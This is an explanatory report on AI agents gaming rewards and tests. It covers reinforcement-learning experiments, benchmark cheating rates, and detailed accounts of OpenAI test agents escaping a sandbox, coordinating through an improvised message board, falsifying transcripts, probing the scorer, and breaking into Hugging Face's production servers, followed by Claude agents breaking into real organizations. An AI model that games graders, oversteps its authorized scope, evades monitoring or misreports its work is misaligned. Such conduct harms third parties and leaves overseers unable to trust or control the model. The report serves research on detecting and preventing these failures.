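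In the Absent Supervisor test, a shortcut crosses a tile that carries a penalty only while a supervisor is present. The hidden score counts the penalty whether or not the supervisor is there. Without any training on the task, GPT-5-mini averaged 28 points of reward but only 13 on the hidden score. In Boat Race, agents earn reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction around a track. GPT-5-mini got stuck stepping on and off a single tile.

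That loop is weak evidence of gaming because it was a poor way to earn reward. It earned 9 points on average, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned 24 by completing laps. The missing instructions also mattered, since another Qwen model's hidden score rose from −9 to 22 when the researchers told it that its objective was to complete laps.

The training experiments are more informative. The researchers trained four smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on the reward alone. Before training, all four did badly on both the reward and the hidden score, with no such gap between the two. After training on Boat Race, the two largest earned about 22 points of reward by moving back and forth on one tile, but their hidden score was close to zero. Completing laps would have earned a hidden score of about 50. In Absent Supervisor, the largest model reached about 40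 points of reward and 25 on the hidden score.

The training method compared four attempts at a time and reinforced the better ones. If a model tries an alternative to its usual route in 1% of attempts, only about 4% of these groups will contain one. The models could already read the grid and head for the nearest reward, so they settled on the shortcut before finding anything better. A prompt that encouraged exploration delayed this but did not prevent it. In these tests, prior knowledge helped the models find the exploit but made it harder for them to find the intended solution.

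The same arithmetic can make a rare exploit common. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs in which small language models solved programming problems in environments with known loopholes. They measured how long a model took to exploit a loophole in at least half of its attempts. Models that cheated more at the start did not necessarily reach this point sooner, and runs with identical settings reached it at different times.

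Cheating became dominant sooner when models made more attempts at each problem. If a model stumbles on a loophole in 1% of attempts, its chance of finding it at least once is 15% in 16 attempts and 47% in 64. Each success earns reward, which makes the next one more likely. Ordering the problems from easy to hard also made cheating worse. By choosing a better order for the same problems, Deng and colleagues trained models for nearly twice as long before cheating became dominant.

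### OpenAI's review of its training runs

Those experiments used small models and simple tasks. After the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, OpenAI looked for a similar pattern in some of its most capable models by searching records of millions of attempts from training and testing. It found that cheating increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident, and that attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure increased over at least one of those runs.

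According to OpenAI, models behaved this way because it sometimes earned reward. They probed most when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken. Training runs are so large that the company could not ensure every task was solvable as intended. In the timestamp task, for example, an agent could not have succeeded using only the interface it was given. Faulty tasks like this reward only agents that look for another way.

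Training also seems to have extended communication between agents from settings where it was permitted to settings where it was not. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official messaging tool. In rare cases, agents without the tool found other ways to communicate, such as leaving notes for one another in shared storage. The overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly level during the run OpenAI examined, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

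Difficulty and persistence strongly affected what agents did during the July tests. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and some of these may have been impossible. Such tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on an improvised message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. Agents with a larger reasoning budget were also more likely to take part.

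This evidence comes from the systems that matter most, but not from a controlled experiment. The models became more capable during training, and a more capable model might probe more even if probing had never been rewarded. To separate the effect of reward from that of capability, OpenAI would have to repeat a run without rewarding such behavior. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) comes closer to a controlled test by comparing two related DeepSeek models on identical tasks. R1-Zero, which had more reinforcement learning, hacked substantially more often than DeepSeek-V3.

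### A habit from training and an exploit from reasoning

Together, these results suggest that a model learns by trial and error during training that looking for shortcuts often earns reward, and then uses reasoning to find the shortcut available in an unfamiliar system. The millions of attempts then take place during the developer's training, and the owner of the unfamiliar system might see only one.

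*Maco-RL* (2026) describes behavior consistent with this. Models working on programming tasks looked for existing solutions instead of writing their own. In one case a model retrieved the solution from the project's version history, in another it copied from a folder of built files, and in a third it used a parallel copy of the source code. A memorized sequence of commands would not have worked in all three. The developers removed these leaks, which blocks those shortcuts but may leave the habit of looking for them. According to Rogero, when Qwen's developers blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

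There is good evidence that trial and error can produce the habit, at least in small models. The gridworld models showed no gap between reward and hidden score until training created one. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that models capable of solving arithmetic puzzles honestly stopped doing so during reinforcement learning, because exploiting the scoring took less effort. The gridworld experiments tested models only on the tasks they had trained on, so they do not show that the habit carries over to a new system. *Countdown-Code* found that reinforcement learning spread the cheating beyond the original kind of task, but it does not establish whether cheating would spread beyond code.

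The chess, airline and BrowseComp cases support the claim that a model can find an exploit by reasoning. Rogero also cites a finding from *Reward Hacking Benchmark* that 72% of hacking episodes included an explicit written rationale. Such a rationale shows that the model described the exploit while carrying it out, but not necessarily that the written reasoning led to it.

The link between the habit and the reasoning has the weakest support. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), which examines shortcuts on science questions, conjectures that models learn to guess and check because reinforcement learning rewards any correct final answer, and it names a controlled training experiment as the next step. The airline case also fits the combined picture poorly, because the loophole lowered the model's score. Training may have rewarded the model for helping users in general, but that is different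 from a habit of cheating.

Trial and error and foresight may also be less separate than this distinction implies. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tested whether models could predict which answers a flawed grader would accept and identify ways to exploit it. In its experiments, models visibly cheated only if they had also developed a measurable ability to do this. Trial and error may therefore teach a model how graders fail, as well as making it more likely to look for failures.

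To test this directly, researchers could train two copies of the same model, one on tasks with loopholes and the other on the same tasks with the loopholes closed, then give both a system that neither had practiced on. If the first copy exploited the new system much more often, and on its first attempt, that would strongly support the combined picture. If both exploited it equally often, the ability to reason about systems would matter more than the habit of exploiting loopholes, and cleaning up training environments would prevent fewer exploits than developers hope.

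## How often language-model agents exploit software flaws to finish tasks

Researchers can count how often an agent takes shortcuts, whether those come from habit or reasoning. Some have built benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) that record attempts to cheat, while others have reviewed transcripts, the full records of what agents wrote and did. The reported rates range from zero to 95%, partly because the tasks and definitions of cheating differ.

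### Benchmarks that record cheating

The *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, designed by the independent researcher Kunvar Thaman, tests whether agents cheat when they could do the work honestly. The agents clean up data, search logs, speed up programs or rebuild datasets, without internet access. A grader that the agents cannot access recomputes the answers, and other software checks the log of every command for signs of cheating. Thaman says the benchmark contains no planted exploits. The benchmark follows the common practice of leaving grading scripts and related files where the agent can read them.

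In one task, agents had to find certain entries in a large log, which takes about eight commands. OpenAI's o3 instead used two commands to find a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader and copy them. In another task, agents had to train a small machine-learning model and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking script, worked out that the script never loaded the model, and submitted an empty file along with invented results.

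These are the rates for six of the 13 models, on the standard tasks and on harder versions of them:

| Model | Cheating on standard tasks | Cheating on harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The two DeepSeek models share an architecture and initial training, but V3's later training relied mainly on examples to imitate, while R1-Zero's relied mainly on reinforcement learning. The gap between their exploit rates appeared in all four families of tasks and is too large to be chance. It does not prove that reinforcement learning was the cause, because their later training may have differed in other ways that matter.

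All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the security startup Gray Swan, covers newer ones. Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals in New* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so the order of the best models is uncertain, but chance cannot explain the gap between the best and worst.

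Gray Swan counts harmful shortcuts as well as exploits of faulty software. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The delete command worked as designed, so the agent did not exploit a software flaw.

Cheating rates can also be high in cybersecurity exercises, where agents have to hack a target within set limits. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 such tasks. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as finding a published solution online, so they passed without cheating only 26.1% of the time.

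An earlier audit by the US standards agency NIST found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. Cheated passes made up about 15% of all runs in Kouremetis's baseline, so the gap remains large even when both rates are measured against all runs rather than only passes. NIST reviewed older transcripts originally used for other purposes, and it warns that it may have missed some cases.

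### Audits of coding tests and long tasks

SWE-bench Pro tests whether agents can make changes to real software projects. Its tasks come from the projects' own histories, and a solution has to pass new tests without breaking anything that already worked. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, the best models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

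Some of those passes came from looking up the answer. The coding company Cursor had an AI auditor read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that the model had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successes. In 57% of all transcripts, it found the fix on the public web, and in 9% it found it in the project's version history, which still contained changes made after the bug.

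Cursor then removed the history, blocked nearly all internet access and reran the tests. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

The two results for Opus 4.8 suggest that it often looked up answers to tasks it could have solved on its own. If 63% of its successes in the open environment were lookups, it solved only about 32% of all the tasks there on its own. Without the leaks, it solved 73%. Assuming that 73% includes every task it had already solved on its own, it could also solve roughly three-quarters of the tasks whose answers it had looked up.

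Closing leaks in the same benchmark cost another highly ranked model 21.48 points, according to *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026).

The nonprofit METR looked for cheating in longer tasks for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), with access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. On the hardest tasks, 16% of successful runs involved cheating, according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. One agent presented a fake screenshot of a web app as proof that it had finished the job.

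Agents can try to exploit software flaws far more often than they succeed. Rogero cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of MirrorCode, where agents recreate complex programs without seeing the source code. The model used various elaborate methods to get the grading rubric out of the testing software.

### What the agents exploited

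The weaknesses in these studies fall into three groups, which differ in how closely they resemble anything outside a test.

| Weakness | Example | Where it exists outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked answers and version history | Opus 4.8 copies the published fix | Rarely for new work, since nobody has published an answer |
| Weak tests and checkers | R1-Zero submits an empty model file | In many real projects |
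| Flaws in the surrounding software | An agent attacks the system running the test | In most large systems, though their owners usually defend them |

Most of the documented cases involve leaks or weak checks. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, faked or skipped steps made up 31% of exploits and leaked information another 24%. Agents that use such openings are more like the walker in Box2D than like someone breaking through security, because the answer file was unprotected.

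Weak tests are common even in benchmarks that people have checked. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an earlier benchmark of the same kind, and found that an incorrect solution could pass in 28.5% of them. Models passed those weakly tested tasks 14 percentage points more often than others that people had rated as equally difficult. This does not show that the models cheated, because an honest mistake can also pass a weak test.

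*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a case much closer to an attack on a defended system. A model was working on a hacking exercise that a setup error had made impossible, and it wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure.

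Attacking surrounding systems was also a common form of cheating in AISI's tests. For example, some models tried to gain extra privileges on machines that were not the target. But these models had instructions to hack something, so attacking the wrong machine was a smaller departure from their task than it would be for an agent asked to fix a spreadsheet.

### What changes the rate

Agents cheat more often on harder tasks. The harder versions of tasks in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* have more data and tighter limits but offer the same shortcuts. On these versions, honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12, and all 13 models cheated more. For models that never cheated on the easier versions, the individual increases are small enough to be chance, but the consistent increase across all 13 models is not. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) similarly says that agents facing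 hard tasks routinely took deceptive or unauthorized actions to complete them or to appear to have completed them.

Thaman also linked tasks into chains, where each step needs the results of the one before. Cheating rose with the length of the chain. Longer chains give agents more chances to cheat, so some increase would happen even if the risk per step stayed constant. At 2% per step, for example, about 4% of two-step chains and 10% of five-step chains would include cheating. But the measured rate jumped at five steps and then leveled off, which constant risk does not explain. Thaman points out that the fifth step is the first whose result agents cannot check for themselves.

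ImpossibleBench (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, October 2025) consists of coding tasks with tests that no honest solution can pass. For example, if the instructions are to write a function that returns 5 but the test requires 6, an agent can pass only by breaking the instructions. This makes cheating easy to count, but the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* notes that such tasks measure something different from tasks where honest work would succeed.

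Telling agents not to cheat has mixed effects. Rogero reproduces a 2025 METR experiment in which a model cheated in 80% of attempts under the original instructions. The rate stayed at 80% when "Please do not cheat" was added, and it was 95% when the model was asked to use only methods the designer probably intended. If METR made 20 attempts with each wording, that difference is only three attempts, so the second request may not have increased cheating.

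More specific instructions worked better in Kouremetis's tests. A prompt that listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, four models cheated more under the stricter prompts. Across all models, the cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test infrastructure, so banning the easiest shortcut can lead some agents to a more serious one.

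Hardening the environment had the largest measured effect. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, it cut cheating from 6.5% to 0.8%, and agents still completed 82.8% of tasks, compared with 83.2% before. The changes were ordinary engineering: hiding files the agent did not need, protecting the grader, varying file names and intermediate results, and verifying each step. Protecting the grader was the most effective single measure, but it removed only 41.5% of the cheating, so most of the benefit came from combining the measures.

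Studies disagree about whether more capable models exploit flaws more. Cursor found that newer Claude models gained more from leaks. Closing the leaks lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on SWE-bench Pro by less than a point and Opus 4.8's by 14.1 points, though GPT models showed no similar increase. The drop was also larger at higher effort. In Jain's figures for a related benchmark, Opus 4.8 lost about 4 points at medium effort and about 9 at the highest setting.

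Rogero reports that more capable models cheated more on ImpossibleBench, except for Claude models, but less on SpecBench, a May 2026 benchmark of long coding projects. This may be partly because ImpossibleBench tasks have no honest solution, so extra ability can only help an agent cheat. SpecBench projects are difficult but possible, so extra ability also helps an agent succeed honestly, which leaves it less need for a shortcut.

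AISI found no clear relationship between capability and how often models tried to cheat in its cyber tests, although every model it analyzed tried at least some of the time. It concludes that the details of training matter a great deal. In the December tracker, Faisal lists Claude Opus 5 at 14.1% and its successor, Opus 5.5, at 4.1%, which fits that conclusion. If training can lower the rate while ability rises, more capable models need not cheat more.

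### Tests as another kind of simulator

A benchmark imitates a job as a physics engine imitates the world, and its designers also make false assumptions. SWE-bench Pro's designers wanted agents to work out fixes themselves, but the environment let agents find existing ones. Defenders of the artifact view can therefore argue that these rates measure careless test design, and can cite how much cheating disappeared after a few repairs.

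This is largely right for leaked answers. In one test, an agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing data. The copy of jq on the test machine was newer than the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent inferred that someone had already solved the problem and looked for the solution. A programmer with a new bug would have no such clue and no published fix to find. If a fix existed, using it would usually be sensible, and Jain accepts that this kind of access is a legitimate part of the task in some tests.

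The objection is less convincing when agents exploit weak tests. The tests in SWE-bench Verified come from real software projects, so an agent that passes them with an incorrect solution could also give the maintainers of those projects incorrect code that passes their tests. The hardening results show that agents had fewer opportunities to cheat, but not that they became less inclined to.

### Ordinary use

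When agents misbehave in records of real work, an artificial test can't be to blame. In August 2026, Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 coding sessions. It found severe cases of agents evading monitoring or review, and of agents misrepresenting their success, each in about 2% of sessions. Some agents added code to a project's main version without permission or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. Others quietly disabled tests after reasoning that they should not.

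Even at a rate of 2% per session, a team that ran 100 sessions would have an 87% chance of at least one severe case of a given type, if sessions were independent. However, these agents mostly misused access they already had and did not need to find a vulnerability. The study is good evidence that agents take unauthorized shortcuts outside tests, but weak evidence about how often they would break into a system to do so.

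Public complaints cannot provide a rate either, because nobody knows how many sessions went without incident. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified user reports, of which an AI classifier labeled 217 as reward hacking and 45 as tampering with tests.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* describes 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR chose 18 from its own evaluations, where it had found more than 100 cheating solutions, and took 24 from public sources, mostly Anthropic's reports on its models. METR believes most of the public cases happened during real use. The catalog probably omits others, since METR relied on what companies noticed or chose to disclose.

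METR grades each of the 44 cases by how far the agent exceeded its task and how much it did to avoid detection. In 25 cases the agent exceeded its task and did something to avoid detection, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

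## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents

Most of the shortcuts in those studies did not require breaking into anything. But in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep programs from affecting anything outside it. They then broke into Hugging Face's production systems, the computers that run its live service. The agents were taking a security test, and nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack another company.

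OpenAI published a short statement in July and a detailed report in August. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

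### A test with unsolvable tasks

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks that measure whether an AI agent can turn a known vulnerability into a working attack. In each task, the agent gets a vulnerable program and has to exploit the vulnerability to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. Willison dates the paper introducing the test to May 11, 2026, two months before the intrusion. The instructions told agents to use only the specified vulnerability and said that any other approach would fail.

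Some tasks could not be solved in the intended way. A program can contain a real bug that nobody can use to get the flag, for example because the program discards the data that the bug affects. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible to solve as intended. That is more than the 22% (198 tasks) that OpenAI's models had never solved.

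Thirty percent of the tasks would be 269, so if the creators' estimate is right, models must have "solved" at least 71 tasks that were impossible as intended. They could have gotten the flag some other way, because OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag.

Of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, 93% were among these 198, so the agents probably looked for other methods because they were failing. Very hard but solvable tasks might have had the same effect.

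### From the sandbox to Hugging Face

The events that led to the intrusion began during training. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access in many of their tasks, but they could install software through Artifactory, a commercial program that the company ran on its own computers. On May 12, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in Artifactory's storage asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the storage as a message board. By May 26, agents had also used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet.

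On June 26, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator access to Artifactory. A security alert led OpenAI's responders to the test the next day, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. Heavy agent activity then made Artifactory unavailable on July 4. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the message board, and resumed its security tests on July 7.

By July 8, agents had used another previously unknown flaw to get back on the internet. That evening, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help on a message board. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents on the board by July 13, a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with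 other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

On July 9, an agent took over a security-testing application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet. Modal's platform remained secure, but the application gave agents a convenient base for further attacks. The next day, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the board.

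Early on July 11, agents used a flaw in Hugging Face's data-processing software to obtain credentials for its production systems. At 16:07 UTC, an agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server for the first time. Less than 13 hours later, agents had administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

About 700 of the 1,200 agents joined the attack, including over 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before it started. Agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

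At about 01:30 on July 12, many agents stopped running at once, including the most important coordinators. The investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13 and disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until July 20, when it was investigating an alert about its own research systems, which agents had also broken into.

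### Answers or the scorer

In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that all the evidence suggested the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". On this account, agents attacked Hugging Face because it might hold answers to the test. Hugging Face's disclosure gives no motive because the company did not yet know which model was involved. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

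Stolen answers would have added little, because the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without the intended vulnerabilities within hours of starting the message board. But some had read the ExploitGym paper, and the group came to believe that a second check would examine each agent's transcript and fail any agent that had obtained its flag improperly. They hoped Hugging Face had records of earlier test runs that would show how this check worked.

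OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so an agent that submitted the flag would have passed no matter how it had obtained the flag. The attack on Hugging Face was therefore largely an attempt to get past a check that the test did not have.

The best evidence on motive is an analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records, so most expressed both. The analysis classed the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. The two motives are hard to separate, because a successful agent's transcript would show both an answer and what the scorer had accepted.

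GPT-5.6 Sol did this classification, and the investigators did not have time to check it in detail. The same model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues warn that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and that they could not rule out deliberate deception.

In August, OpenAI moved closer to their conclusion. It still called looking up solutions online a primary driver of the incident, but added that in many cases agents had found the correct flag days earlier and continued the attack because of what they believed about the grader.

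Some behavior fits neither explanation. Of the 100 agents, 21 mentioned helping other agents or strengthening the group. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own attempts but could give the others information about the scorer. One noted that it had a large budget left, then reasoned that its own chance of success was already close to zero. OpenAI suspects this collaboration was a habit carried over from training.

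The evidence for all these motives comes mainly from what the agents wrote as they worked. Such text can leave out or misstate the real cause of an action, but it would be surprising if hundreds of agents had written about a scorer that played no part in their decisions.

### Real flaws in the service of a score

The intrusion combined the two kinds of exploit. The agents exploited environment dynamics by using flaws in real software to change what real computers did, but the purpose concerned outcome measurement. If the purpose was to get answers, the case resembles the agent that copied a hidden program, since a stolen flag would be correct but would not show that the agent could carry out the attack. If it was to fool the scorer, the agents were trying to corrupt the measurement itself.

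Three projects for fooling the scorer made up most of the activity on the board until the attack on Hugging Face became the main focus. The projects closely match the three routes from an action to a reward that Everitt and colleagues described.

| What agents tried to change | Part of the route to reward | Progress by July 13 |
|---|---|---|
| The program they had to attack, by substituting an easier one | State of the world | They built easier versions, but the investigators never saw one replace the original |
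| The record of their own actions | Observation channel | They falsified small parts of at least 96 transcripts but apparently never altered earlier entries |
| The scorer | Reward function | They learned part of the command that runs it but did not find a general way around it |

The falsified entries the investigators found were obvious, small-scale tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that reach its graders and monitors. This claim is hard to reconcile with the false entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators, unless the graders and monitors rely on different records.

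The agents' mistake about the scorer has no counterpart in the simulator cases, where a designer misunderstands the environment and the optimizer gains from the error. In July, OpenAI had false beliefs about its sandbox, but the agents were also wrong about how OpenAI would grade them. The sliding walker could not make such a mistake, because its search responded only to scores it had actually received. An agent that reasons about its grader can do damage while pursuing a reward that is not available.

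### Which conditions the real systems met

The incident met some of the five conditions for a real-world exploit because of how real systems work, and others largely because of the test.

Both companies relied on false assumptions in their actual operations. OpenAI treated Artifactory as a safe way to deliver software to isolated agents, and Hugging Face ran its data-processing software on files uploaded by strangers. Both programs contained zero-days, and neither was built for the test. Users had also exposed real credentials through ordinary carelessness. The unsolvable tasks came from the test itself.

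Access to Hugging Face did not depend on the test either. The company has to accept datasets from the public to do its job, so anyone with an account could send it a malicious one. The sandbox made Hugging Face harder to reach than it would be for the many working agents that have internet access from the start.

The test contributed most by making a very large search possible. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once, let many of them work for days, and gave some far more computing effort than its products offer. Few customers would put that much effort into one problem. The agents also pooled what they learned on the message board. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached even with much more time.

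But the agents needed little practice on the target itself. Hugging Face logged just over 17,000 events during the attack, whereas box surfing took 380 million episodes, each much longer than an event. The agents found flaws in a live system they could not reset and, according to OpenAI, did so without access to its source code. This largely answers the objection that agents cannot practice enough outside a simulator, at least for software.

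The objective did not reward the attack. OpenAI says the agents' efforts brought "no improvement on evaluation score". But OpenAI's review of its training runs found that training had sometimes rewarded similar probing, and in July the agents expected the attack to help. That expectation seems to be enough for an agent that plans ahead to attempt an exploit. A developer therefore cannot rule out an exploit by checking that the grader gives no credit for it, because the agent may still expect credit.

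Defenders stopped the attack only after agents had been inside Hugging Face's systems for about two days, over a weekend. The company's monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts, had flagged the intrusion. When staff tried to analyze the attack with commercial models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained attack code. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own computers, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days.

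OpenAI had more time and more warnings. In late May, six weeks before the intrusion, an internal team saw agents using the message board and the internet, but the people who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was. The company already had monitors that read models' written reasoning but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The failure happened at a real company, but better monitoring could probably have prevented it.

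### Reduced safeguards and an invitation to hack

The task in ExploitGym is to attack software, so an agent that attacks the wrong software is doing something close to its assigned work. This limits what the incident shows about agents with other jobs. But one of the first attacks on Artifactory happened outside any security test. According to OpenAI, on May 8 an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet that linked to files it could not open. It tried to exploit Artifactory to get online, and failed. The hacking test probably made an attack more likely, but an ordinary task the agent could not finish was enough to prompt an attempt.

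OpenAI had also switched off safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents ran without the filters that block dangerous requests, the standing instructions that OpenAI's products give a model, or the second model that reviews risky actions. After the incident, the company built a test of how often agents compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. It found that its production set-up can cut the rate more than 100-fold.

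That is the strongest evidence for blaming the test conditions, but OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary. It attributes the result to the ChatGPT set-up in one passage and to Codex, its coding product, in another, and it gives only the ratio, not the rates. If 3% of agents attacked infrastructure when the safeguards were absent, a 100-fold reduction would leave 0.03%, or about six in 20,000. A single agent can matter a great deal if it shares a working method with others, as several did in July.

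The reduction also applies only where developers use the production set-up. Companies have to test dangerous abilities with some safeguards off, or they will measure the safeguards instead of the model. *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the security specialist Joshua Saxe, who called OpenAI's testing "totally normal" and said the industry had done it for years. He thought the models had become powerful enough for failures in such tests to affect real systems.

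### Cheating, bad engineering or misalignment

Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejected the idea that the AI had gone rogue. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker, adding that it did so by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, partly disagreed. He thought "rogue" was accurate if it meant behavior far outside what OpenAI intended rather than malicious goals, and said hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task.

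Both men spoke in July, before the detailed reports appeared, and those reports favor Hobbhahn's reading. The agents' instructions limited them to one vulnerability, and agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. Wijk and colleagues found no case of an agent deciding that the attack was an intended part of the task. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". Woodward's reading still holds in one respect, since nothing in the reports suggests that the agents wanted to harm Hugging Face for its own sake.

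Haldar regards the incident as mainly a systems problem and argues that basic engineering would have made a large difference. He says agents should not be able to alter the records of their own actions, and that ordinary monitoring of network traffic should have revealed what they were doing. The months of missed warnings support his view. But his argument does more to explain how the agents got so far than why they tried. A stronger sandbox might have kept them away from Hugging Face without making them less willing to attack it.

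Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, calls the intrusion a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways its creators did not intend. He accepts that the test suggested hacking, that OpenAI had removed some safeguards and that the sandbox may have been poorly built. But he thinks it misses the point to say that the AI was only doing what OpenAI told it to do. He compares the AI to the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that also does what it was told when it converts the whole world into paperclips, because its instruction was to make as many as possible.

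Alexander's description fits the agents' efforts to pass the test, but fits less well with those that gave up their own chances of passing to help others. He also asked whether the AI would have manipulated Hugging Face's staff if that had been the easiest way to get the answers. The August reports contain one relevant case, in which an agent suggested emailing a dataset's owner to request access and asked the others on the board whether they objected. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get around security), and the first agent complied.

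This restraint was real but inconsistent, since the same group was breaking into the company's servers. Some agents refused to take part. Another wrote that it should not do unauthorized harm, but went ahead after a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did.

Alexander also wondered whether a smarter AI would have covered its tracks. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks but rarely about hiding from people. In the clearest example of hiding from people, an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description.

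OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, told Straight Arrow for its article *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI's initial announcement was "very obviously" public relations first and an apology second. A company that sells AI has something to gain from describing its models as extraordinarily capable. But Hugging Face had reported an intrusion run from start to finish by AI agents five days before OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own.

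The METR and Redwood researchers took no payment for their investigation, though OpenAI set the investigation's dates, could redact non-public information and gave them free use of its models. The agreed scope excluded the questions of whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done anything more harmful in other circumstances. The answers to both heavily affect how serious a warning the incident is.

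## Agents that took real systems for a simulation

After OpenAI announced that its test agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic looked for similar incidents in 141,006 runs of security tests in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, models broke into the systems of three real organizations. The two organizations Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins.

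The agents were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a machine on a made-up network and retrieve a secret. Anthropic told them that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. But because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the exercises, the test machines could reach the open internet, so the agents did not have to escape from a sandbox. The instructions also set no limits on where to look for the secret.

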